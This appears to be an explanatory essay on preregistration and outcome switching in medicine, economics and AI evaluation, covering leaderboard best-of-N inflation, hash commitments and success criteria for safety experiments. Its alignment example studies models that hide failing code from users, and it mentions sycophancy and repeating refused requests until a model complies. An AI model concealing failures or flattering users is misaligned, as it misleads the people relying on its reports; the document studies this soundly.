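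The journals published 173 of the 419 manuscripts. The published primary outcome matched one that the researchers had clearly registered before enrolment in 40 of 105 papers (38%) under usual review, and in 27 of 68 (40%) with the data sheet. In the statistical model, the sheet reduced matching by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a 27-point reduction to a 15-point increase. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

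PRE-REPORT also set reviewers a difficult task. Of the 419 manuscripts, 168 described trials that the researchers had registered late or not at all. Reviewers can't fix that once a trial is over, so a journal could only reject such papers. The measure of success also did not count cases where authors kept a switched outcome but openly declared the switch, as CONSORT asks. The sheet might therefore have prompted more disclosure without improving the measured result.

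*Discrepancy review* (2022) describes a more forceful version, in which a journal assigns one reviewer solely to compare the registration with the manuscript and list what the authors should fix or disclose. The researchers tried it on 21 manuscripts at two journals, which later published 12 of them. Authors fully addressed 31 of the 59 comments on those 12 and partly addressed another 10. Three papers accounted for 13 of the 17 unaddressed comments.

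The first version of this check took a median of 105 minutes per clinical trial. The team then cut it to eight guiding questions, which took 28 minutes. Reviewers tended to agree on the substantial discrepancies but often disagreed about how serious a problem was.

This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, and only five of the 18 invited journals agreed to take part, so it cannot show that the check reduces switching. The team calculates that a proper trial would need only 49 manuscripts per group to detect a fall from 33% to 10% in the share with a switched primary outcome.

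Journals can also require authors to disclose changes themselves. Under the 2025 edition of CONSORT, authors must give the registration date, which reveals late registration, and say where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan. They must also report and explain important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that the trial's steering committee approve the protocol before assigning any participant to a treatment, and the full analysis plan before the dataset closes for analysis.

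One of its examples of good reporting is a trial whose original primary outcome was death from any cause. A monitoring board noticed, without seeing which group was which, that fewer patients were dying than expected, which would leave the trial too small to give an answer. The steering committee therefore added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart problems, which the plan had already listed as the first secondary outcome. The report explains all this, so a reader can see that the committee was not chasing a favourable result.

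*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites evidence that journals endorsing the checklist publish better trial reports. But the five journals in COMPare were all listed as endorsers, and most of their papers still broke the rule on outcomes. Editors also need to return papers that don't follow the checklist.

### The detail of the plan

Checking a paper against a plan achieves little if the plan is vague. The American Economic Association runs a registry that requires only a minimal entry. Researchers can also attach a pre-analysis plan, a detailed advance statement of which hypotheses they will test and how, and about half do. Brodeur and colleagues used this difference to separate the effect of registering from the effect of planning in detail. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles reporting randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to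 2021. Of these studies, 83 were preregistered, 44 with a plan and 39 without.

Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting analyses, or choosing which ones to report, until the p-value falls below a threshold such as 5%. One of their methods compares the number of results just below the threshold with the number just above it. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the two numbers should be about equal, so a surplus on the significant side is suspicious.

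Preregistration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking or publication bias, but studies with a pre-analysis plan showed less of both, at least around the 5% significance threshold. Among preregistered trials, those that explicitly discussed their sample size also showed less p-hacking. A detailed plan rules out choices like those Kahan and Jairath found in the blood-transfusion trial.

The economists who attached plans did so voluntarily, and careful researchers may both write plans and avoid p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. Researchers could then write thin plans just to satisfy the rule. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a study by Ofosu and Posner of 195 existing plans from economics and political science, which found them not comprehensive enough to achieve their purpose.

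The definition of preregistration was also generous, since it covered any study registered before the trial's end date. Brodeur and colleagues rightly call their own study exploratory, because they cannot prove that they posted their plan before running any analyses.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A registered report removes much of the motive for switching outcomes. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal, which arranges peer review and provisionally accepts the paper before the study begins. If the researchers follow the plan, the journal will publish whatever they find.

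*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

However, part of the gap could come from which studies researchers choose to submit as registered reports. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the original finding. Researchers may also prefer the format when they suspect that their hypothesis is wrong, because a journal might otherwise reject a negative result. Both habits would lower the share of positive results even if the format did not change how researchers analysed their data.

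Selection of this kind can explain a low figure for registered reports, but 96% is still too high to be believable for ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is a common target, only about 80% of papers should report support. Many failures must have disappeared from the ordinary literature through switching, selective reporting or non-publication. The comparison is good evidence of that problem, but weaker evidence of how much of it registered reports would solve.

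The format also combines an advance plan with a publication decision made without knowledge of the results. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) argues that journals can make such decisions without requiring an advance plan, since reviewers can judge a study without knowing how it came out. That should reduce publication bias, but if the study is already finished, the researchers have seen their data and may have switched outcomes before submitting.

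The same paper argues that public data and materials are enough for others to find and run any relevant tests that went unpublished. This is true of selective reporting, but public data helps less with outcome switching, because a dataset shows which outcomes the researchers measured but not which one they had chosen as the test of success.

The published case against preregistration in AI is that it could make p-hacking worse. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gives arguments on both sides for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The argument in favour is that if preregistration makes negative results easier to publish, researchers have less reason to keep adjusting models and data until something looks significant.

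The argument against registration uses the example of a researcher testing whether one component of a model helps it recognise the sentiment of a text. If the component doesn't seem to help, and she wants to establish that negative result properly, she has to update the registration with the first experiment, a new hypothesis and a new experiment. It may be easier to keep adjusting the model until the component appears to work. She may also be more invested in her prediction because she committed to it, and so read the results in its favour.

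These worries are plausible, but no measurements back them up, and the economics evidence points the other way for detailed plans. The first worry is also weaker for registered reports, because the journal has already agreed to publish a negative result. It is stronger when an AI company announces results on its own website, because no journal has agreed to publish a null result and the company still has a motive to find a positive one.

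### A false claim of preregistration

Even a strong remedy fails if nobody checks whether researchers used it. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023) described four laboratories that discovered 16 new effects and then repeated one another's experiments. About 86% of the repeats succeeded, far more than in earlier replication projects. The paper credited this to rigorous practices, including large samples and preregistration. Brian Nosek, the lead author of *The Preregistration Revolution*, was a coauthor.

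Two other researchers, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, examined the project's records and raised concerns, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The paper had stated that its analyses were preregistered. According to the retraction notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, and had selected outcomes and analyses with knowledge of the data. The project's original question was whether effects shrink as researchers keep repeating an experiment.

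The retraction does not discredit the individual experiments, which the laboratories had preregistered. But it removes what had looked like strong support for preregistration. It also shows how easily an inaccurate claim of preregistration can pass peer review at a leading journal, even among people who know exactly what the term means.

### The remedies compared

The effects in this table are not comparable with one another, because each study measured something different.

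| Remedy | Type of evidence | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory registration | Before-and-after comparison of 55 heart trials | Share showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%; registration's contribution is unknown |
| Letters to journals after publication | 58 letters, no comparison group | 23 published; one trial's outcomes formally corrected |
| Registry details for peer reviewers | Randomised trial at 13 journals | None detected: outcomes matched in 40% of papers, against 38% under usual review |
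| A reviewer assigned to compare plan and paper | 21 manuscripts, no comparison group | Authors fully addressed 31 of 59 comments; effect on switching unknown |
| CONSORT's disclosure rules | Association between journals' endorsement and quality of reporting | Effect on switching unknown; 58 of 67 trials in five endorsing journals had undeclared discrepancies |
| Preregistration without a detailed plan | Comparison of published economics trials | None detected |
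| Preregistration with a pre-analysis plan | Same comparison; researchers chose whether to write a plan | Less p-hacking and publication bias around the 5% threshold |
| Registered reports | Comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers | 44% positive results, against 96%; selection may explain part of the gap |

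## Recording a prediction so that it cannot be altered or hidden

A registry can prove that a text existed on a certain date and show every attempt someone made. A lab can prove the date with almost no effort and without revealing the text. Showing every attempt is harder because people also have to record their failures.

### Dating a text without revealing it

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, it is 64 characters long whether the file holds one word or a whole book. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash, or to find two texts that share one. A lab can therefore publish the hash of a prediction now and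 the prediction itself later:

1. Write the prediction in a plain text file, with the rules for judging it, and add a long string of random characters.
2. Calculate the hash and keep an exact copy of the file, since even an extra space would change the hash.
3. Publish the hash somewhere that shows a reliable date and that the author cannot edit.
4. When the result is known, publish the file. Anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches.

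The random characters are there because many predictions are easy to guess. If a lab hashed only the sentence "We will release our next model on 14 May", a rival could hash the same sentence with each date in the year and see which hash matched the published one.

Where the researcher keeps the hash also matters. d3banjan's *Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers* suggests storing it inside the plan file, with a short script that refuses to start the experiment if the plan has changed. d3banjan estimates that the first plan takes 30 minutes to write and later ones take 10. This check takes little effort and guards against quietly changing one's own mind, but it proves nothing to anyone else, because the researcher could rewrite the plan and calculate a new hash. Dates in a researcher's own code repository are also weak evidence, because the researcher can set them.

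### Open, embargoed and hashed predictions

Publishing only a hash of a prediction keeps it more private than registering it. With open registration, the registry publishes the full text immediately. With embargoed registration, it keeps the text private until a later date. The Center for Open Science allows embargoes of up to four years.

| | Open registration | Embargoed registration | Bare hash |
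|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text at first | Everyone | The registry and anyone the author chooses | Only the author |
| What happens if the author says nothing more | The text is already public | The registry publishes it when the embargo ends | The text stays secret |
| Main cost to a lab with secrets | Rivals learn its plans | It must trust the registry and guess how long the secret will matter | It gets little credit until it reveals the text |

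An embargo suits most predictions that contain commercial secrets, because the prediction becomes public when the embargo ends, even if it was wrong. A lab that publishes only a hash can hide a failed prediction by never mentioning it again.

Some predictions are dangerous to publish. Suppose a lab predicts that its next model could guide a novice through a particular step in making a pathogen. Open registration would reveal which step to try, and an embargo would only delay that. Publishing only a hash of the prediction would keep the step secret, but outsiders couldn't check the prediction. The lab could instead publish the hash and show the prediction to an outside evaluator, who would confirm that the two matched and announce only whether the prediction came true.

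*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an informal proposal, points out that if a researcher registers a study and then doesn't publish it, the silence may suggest that the result was dangerous. A hash reduces this risk, provided the researcher doesn't say what the study is about.

### Why a date is not enough

A forecaster can always appear to have been right by recording a prediction for every outcome and revealing only the correct one. Suppose someone writes ten files about when AI will first run a large company without human help. Nine files each name a different year from 2027 to 2035, and the tenth predicts that it will not happen by the end of 2035. The forecaster posts the ten hashes from ten anonymous accounts and later reveals the correct file. Anyone who checks will find that the hash matches and the date is genuine.

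Longer lists of predictions need more files, but hashing a file takes almost no computing time. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A forecaster who hashes a file for each set can always reveal one with a perfect score.

The usual way to stop an author from revealing only the hashed predictions that came true is to put every prediction in one file, or number them in a public list, and count as wrong any that the author never reveals. This works only if readers know about all of the author's accounts. A registry can check identities, but social media sites generally don't. Without such a check, a revealed prediction deserves little weight unless the author publicly drew attention to its hash when posting it, under their own name, and said which question it answered.

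A registration date is also weak evidence that a prediction came before the result if the experiment takes only seconds. A medical team that registers a trial before enrolling anyone cannot know how it will turn out, but a researcher studying a language model could run an experiment in the morning, register a matching prediction at noon, and run the experiment again in the afternoon. Registration is more convincing when the result could not yet have existed, such as when the lab had not finished training the model or an outside group was still writing the test.

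### The best of 27 equal systems

Even without making predictions, people can hide attempts by measuring many systems in private and publishing only the best score. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each version's measured score is its true score plus some random error. The standard error is the typical size of that error.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, each version has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above its true level. By the same arithmetic as for multiple outcomes, the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard errors too high.

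| Equally good versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few versions. With 27 versions, the winner's score is on average about two standard errors above its true level. Researchers conventionally report a margin of about that size on either side of a score, so an average winner's true level is at the bottom of its reported range. A reader who doesn't know about the other 26 versions would take the middle of the range as the best guess.

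In practice the versions would differ, and a company that picks the top scorer would tend to pick a better model, so part of the gain is real. The company can separate that part from luck by testing the winner again on fresh data, because luck in the first test does not carry over.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were testing many private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models. Visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom.

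The site let companies see their variants' results in private and choose which variant to make public. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in battles they collected between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab testing variants this way.

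They then tried it themselves by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of the second gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed several of the researchers' claims. They replied that the identical copies had overlapping error margins, so the difference between them was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best score benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they were the conventional two standard errors, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points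 too high, which is more than the gap between the two copies.

Arena also denied favouring large labs, saying that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues say this policy was unstated and that they learned of it only while talking to the organisers. An equal right to submit variants would still favour whichever company could afford to make the most.

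Nobody can tell from the study how much luck raised Meta's published score, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores. Their simulations don't settle the question either, since the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the basic statistical argument holds regardless.

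Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of private variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, include neither measure. Companies may still test several unnamed variants, receive the scores privately and withdraw a variant partway through testing.

Arena's rules address luck by marking a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Fresh votes would remove the inflation if Arena discarded the earlier ones, but the rules don't specify whether it does. If half of the votes behind a final score came from the private test, about half of the inflation would remain. Readers still can't see how many variants a company tried.

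### A release with a known denominator

Calculating a success rate requires the total number of attempts, including failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced an unreleased model's new results on ten problems. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many problems the company had paid to attempt without success. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on an unconfirmed rumour that the total was about 500. The success rate would be about 2% if the model had tried 500 problems and 50% if it had tried 20, but the announcement could have looked the same in both cases.

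*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published by a group of mathematicians on 29 September 2026, recommends that a lab releasing many results at once state how many problems of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve and how it chose the problems. It draws on more than 600 survey replies.

A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice, and it published statistics on attempted problems. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

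Readers can therefore calculate that the model produced something worth releasing on about 9% of the problems it attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of all the problems it attempted.

Counting the failed attempts also raises the amount of computing per result. OpenAI said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as much on average, the total was about 32 hours for each problem with a result.

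Knowing how many problems the model tried also helps readers estimate how many results may be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after release because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Suppose the model wrote a convincing but false proof for 1% of the problems it tried, and nobody caught these before release. Of the 4,000 problems, 40 would have false proofs, so about 11% of the 372 results would be wrong. If the model had needed only 400 attempts to get 372 results, just four would be wrong. This concern does not apply to theorems whose proofs a computer has checked.

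A correct proof is still correct no matter how many times the model failed. On a leaderboard, by contrast, choosing the best of many noisy scores makes the published score misleading. Failures in mathematics still matter for judging what the model can do and how likely it is to solve the next problem someone gives it.

Even for that purpose, readers should interpret the 9% with care. Leech and colleagues note that it is far below the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but a harder set of problems could explain the drop. The 4,000 is also OpenAI's own count. A lab could make such a count easier to check by publishing a hash of its problem list before starting, then releasing the list with the results. Readers could then see whether the lab had dropped any problems.

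### A registry for AI safety experiments

AI safety researchers can already use general registries. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* discusses a dedicated one, linked to a journal open to null results (findings of no detectable effect). Researchers would submit their plans in advance and ideally be guaranteed publication, as with a registered report.

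This could stop teams from unknowingly repeating one another's failures. The proposal also suggests that automated researchers might one day learn from thousands of small experiments that no person would have time to read about.

The registry would have considerable drawbacks. A failed experiment is weak evidence against a method if the researcher ran it badly, so competent reviewers would have to check each entry, and they may have more valuable work to do. Companies would keep some of their work private. If the registry left out hazardous topics, a novice might be able to identify them from the gaps, although the author suspects that this argument is too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field.

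The biggest obstacle is probably incentives, because the researcher who writes up a null result does the work while other people get most of the benefit. Journals could require medical researchers to register their studies, but they can't require this of AI companies that publish on their own websites. Funders may have more influence, at least over researchers outside the companies.

The author concludes that the registry doesn't seem like a very good idea, given its cost and chance of success. Cheaper options include small grants for writing up null results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

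That verdict is reasonable for a registry with its own journal and reviewers, but a much simpler registry could be worthwhile. Before an experiment, a researcher could record the question, the model and the primary outcome in a few lines, and afterwards add whether it worked. Nobody would have to review these entries. They wouldn't explain why an experiment failed, but they would show how many experiments were attempted, including the failures.

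At workshops held alongside the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021, machine-learning researchers tried accepting study plans before there were results. The organisers of a planned journal for alignment research intend to begin mainly with theory, and one of them considers this kind of review a low priority because theoretical work is less prone to publication bias than fields such as experimental psychology. That is a fair reason for a theory journal, but it doesn't apply to experiments on language models, where it is easiest to make attempts without recording them.

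## Success and failure criteria for an alignment experiment

A dated record proves little if it contains only the claim that "our method reduces deception". The researcher also has to write down what would count as success and failure, in enough detail that a stranger could reach the same verdict from the results.

Suppose the lab from the opening example runs its follow-up study, with the coding exercise as the primary outcome. The lab gives models programming tasks they cannot fully complete, then checks whether they admit this or hide it. One group of trials, or arm, uses a model trained with the new method, and the other uses a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

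| What to fix | Too loose | Precise enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The method reduces deception | The method makes this model hide fewer failures on coding tasks |
| Measure | Honesty when coding | Share of trials in which the model's last message implies that a failing program works |
| Model | Our small model | A named checkpoint, with a hash of its weights |
| Prompts and settings | Standard prompts | The full text of every prompt, plus the temperature, tools and token limit |
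| Scoring | An AI judge | The judge's exact version and prompt, and what happens if it gives no verdict |
| Exclusions | Bad responses removed | Refusals count as not hiding a failure; a task that crashes twice leaves both arms |
| Sample size | Enough to see an effect | 4,000 trials per arm, with no look at the results before the end |
| Threshold | A significant fall | A fall of more than 5 percentage points |
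| Conclusion | Written afterwards | One sentence for each possible result |

Some of these details can change a verdict on their own. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how safety scores depend on test conditions. Llama 4 often reasons aloud before answering multiple-choice questions, and taking its last answer instead of its first raised its score on a bias test from 76.7% to 93.0%. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro's safety score fell by 1.6 points if Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and rose by 0.6 points if he excluded them.

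In a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras describes a joint exercise from 2024. Official bodies in the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same maths test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to their token limits and how they extracted the answers.

### The free choices in an experiment on AI agents

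Hofman and colleagues proposed preregistration for predictive modelling in 2023. Vaccaro extends the idea to experiments that treat language models as participants.

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results. They cover the model, the software around it, the prompts, the tasks, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Many have no real counterpart in a study of people. For example, a researcher can give the model more tokens to think with in one arm of the experiment, wipe its memory between trials, move an instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, or repeat a refused request until the model complies.

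The bias Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways was anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen just before it. The versions combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the index Vaccaro used, 0 means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

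Some of that spread is probably real, because the nine models may well differ in how much a number shifts their answers, and some questions may produce more anchoring than others. Only the outlier rule is purely an analysis choice. A researcher could mislead readers by reporting a "consistent" bias across three models without mentioning the other six.

Under Vaccaro's proposed template, researchers specify the exact model version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not just "GPT-4"), the date of access, the settings, the computing budget and the full text of every prompt. A researcher who plans to test several models or prompts must list and report them all. A plan can have stages if the researcher writes the rules for them in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher runs a pilot, then adds 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20% or switches to harder questions if it is above 90%.

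The most useful part of the template is probably the record of pilot runs, where the researcher states how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Suppose someone tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that worked best. Running it on fresh tasks is a fair test of that prompt, though the result may not hold for the other fourteen. Rerunning it on the pilot tasks with the model's randomness set to zero would mostly repeat the earlier answers, including any that were right by luck.

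Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, argued in 2023 that preregistration suits traditional experiments, which are expensive to run. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. People who review existing studies can also reanalyse them as often as they like at almost no cost, and they now widely accept registration.

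The objection from Horton and colleagues has some merit, since anyone who doubts the result of an inexpensive experiment can rerun it with different prompts. But Vaccaro thinks reviewers working to deadlines are unlikely to do so. The published code would show them only the version that worked. The objection is also weak for experiments that train a model, which outsiders can't repeat for a dollar. A reasonable compromise is to explore without a plan and preregister the one run that will support a public claim.

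Researchers can easily run a cheap experiment first and register it afterwards, so Vaccaro's template also includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that this doesn't guarantee compliance, but researchers who had already collected data would have to lie about it rather than just not mention it.

### Success, failure or inconclusive

A statistically significant result tells the lab only that the effect is probably not zero. With enough trials, a fall in deception from 30% to 29% would qualify. The lab needs a rule that takes account of the size of the effect, and it can get one by comparing a 95% confidence interval with a threshold it has already chosen, here an improvement of 5 percentage points:

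- **Success:** the whole interval lies above 5 points.
- **Failure:** the whole interval lies below 5 points.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes 5 points.

If the two arms have rates of bad behaviour p₁ and p₂, and each has n independent trials, the interval is approximately:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose bad behaviour falls from 30% to 22% with 1,000 trials per arm. The standard error of the difference is 1.95 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 3.8 points. The estimated improvement is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 11.8. The interval excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant, but the true improvement could still be less than 5 points.

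| Trials per arm | Rate of bad behaviour | 95% interval for the improvement | Statistically significant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% to 22% | 4.2 to 11.8 points | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 4,000 | 30% to 22% | 6.1 to 9.9 points | Yes | Success |
| 4,000 | 30% to 27.5% | 0.5 to 4.5 points | Yes | Failure |
| 200 | 30% to 30% | −9.0 to 9.0 points | No | Inconclusive |

The lab could announce a "significant reduction in deception" in any of the top three rows. In the bottom row, it might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the method failed. It saw no improvement, but it ran too few trials to rule out a large one.

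The rule is strict enough that a method whose true improvement is exactly 5 points has only a 2.5% chance of counting as a success, so the lab should work out its sample size beforehand. If the true improvement is 8 points, a study with 1,000 trials per arm has about a one-in-three chance of showing success, and raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,300 per arm. If the true improvement is only 6 points, an 80% chance would take about 31,000 per arm. A lab that can't run that many trials should expect an inconclusive result or choose a different threshold before it starts.

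Running 4,000 trials on one trained model measures that model precisely, but the lab wants to make a claim about the training method, and training again from a different random seed might give a different result. If the rate of bad behaviour varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interval for the method's effect would run from about −0.5 to 16.5 points, even with 4,000 trials per arm. The lab has to train several models in each arm or limit its claim to the two it trained.

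The lab may also want to claim that the method leaves something unchanged, such as the model's coding ability. It can't infer this from the lack of a significant difference. Equivalence testing starts with an equivalence margin, the largest difference that the researchers agree in advance is too small to matter. They can claim equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the usual procedure uses a separate test at the 5% level for each edge of the margin.

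Showing that a method has little or no effect takes a lot of data. With 100 trials per arm and a 30% rate in both, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −11 to 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 2 points, the lab would need about 9,000 trials per arm, even if the method had no effect.

### A large preregistered study of safety scores

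Gringras used a 2-point margin to study scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to let it use tools or work in stages. Safety tests usually test the model without a scaffold, so a good score may not apply to the finished product.

The study compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the original may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

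Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models under all four conditions, producing 62,808 responses. The questions tested whether the models showed bias, repeated common misconceptions, told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy) and refused the right requests. Gringras excluded 2,696 responses and analysed the remaining 60,112. Most of the exclusions were 2,000 answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro. This kind of error is a good reason to log the exact model version for every response.

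The registered margin was 2 percentage points either way, which Gringras judged to be the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. A 2-point drop in safety is a larger proportional increase in unsafe answers for a model that starts out safer. It would double the unsafe answers from a model that is 98% safe, but add only about 7% to those from a model that is 70% safe.

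The table gives the change in the percentage of safe answers compared with direct questioning.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |
| All four together | −0.8 (equivalent) | −0.8 (equivalent) | −7.3 |

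Overall, map-reduce caused about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The falls for ReAct and the critic were each statistically significant and also equivalent to no change. Both can be true because a sample this large can detect a difference too small to matter.

The finding of equivalence also held up better than the finding of significance. Every model answered the same questions under each condition, and Gringras's intervals accounted for this pairing. A cruder calculation that ignores it gives wider 95% intervals. These include zero for both scaffolds, so neither fall is significant, but they stay inside the margin. Both falls also stopped being significant when Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6. Gringras had reason to check this because that model had helped build most of the testing software.

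The bottom row of the table can mislead. With the critic, models did 7.6 points worse on bias and 4.1 points better on misconceptions, and these differences largely cancelled out. Averaging across models can also hide large differences. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 resisted it 18.8 points more often, so the average barely changed. "Equivalent overall" was the correct conclusion under the registered rule, but it is little help to someone choosing a scaffold for one model and one purpose. Researchers who register a pooled measure in advance should also register the separate results they will report alongside it.

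Gringras also registered four directional predictions about particular tests. Only the prediction that the critic would make models less sycophantic held up. The prediction that no scaffold would affect the misconceptions test, which Gringras had chosen as a control, failed badly.

#### The scoring rule

Software can score a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with a key. Refusals are harder to score, since a model can decline in many ways. Gringras had registered a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score them, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword search. The keyword search and the judge agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

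Gringras then compared the two scorers on five exploratory findings, and the keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. It flagged 39.3% of the scaffolds' intermediate steps as leaking information that the model should have withheld, while the judge flagged 4.4%. A 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared under the judge. On borderline requests, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points when scored by keywords, but moved 3.6 points the other way when scored by the judge. A division of the models into three types of safety behaviour held only in part. The fifth finding, a fall in needless refusals under map-reduce, held up.

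Gringras blames wordy refusals, which the keyword program mistook for partial compliance. The judge can also make mistakes, but a second judge model agreed with it on about 95% of the answers they both scored. Registering the judge in advance did not stop Gringras from using the keyword program, but it provided a stated method to return to, chosen before anyone knew which scorer would give the more exciting results.

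#### The wrong test items

The most instructive mistake was testing sycophancy with questions that measured something else. Gringras first used items from a set about models' knowledge of themselves, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer to that question is a factual error unrelated to flattering the user.

Gringras addressed this in an addendum that added 500 questions where a user expresses an opinion and the model has to decide whether to go along with it. The study kept the original items under an accurate name, as a control for whether scaffolds disrupt factual recall in general. Keeping them was much better than quietly deleting them, because readers can see both the mistake and the results.

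However, Gringras switched the items after data collection had begun, and the paper gives no date for the addendum, so readers can't tell how much Gringras knew about the results by then. Nothing suggests that Gringras chose the new items for their results, and the original ones clearly had to be replaced. Still, the one directional prediction that succeeded was about sycophancy, so it depends on the replacement items and deserves a little less confidence than if they had been in the original plan.

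The record of changes is also inconsistent. In March, Gringras listed two departures from the plan: the ReAct scaffold had no tools, and the critic scaffold allowed two rounds of revision. The October version describes three tools and one round of revision, as registered. A reader comparing the two would be unsure what the models had been able to do. Vaccaro recommends archiving the complete inputs and outputs of such experiments, which would settle questions like this.

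### Writing the conclusion before the result

A researcher can follow every rule so far and still describe a failure as "promising". One safeguard is to write the concluding sentences in advance. For the coding study, the lab might register these:

- **Success:** "The method reduced hidden failures on these tasks by more than 5 points."
- **Failure:** "The method did not reduce hidden failures on these tasks by 5 points."
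- **Inconclusive:** "We cannot tell whether the method reduced hidden failures by 5 points, and we will not describe it as effective."

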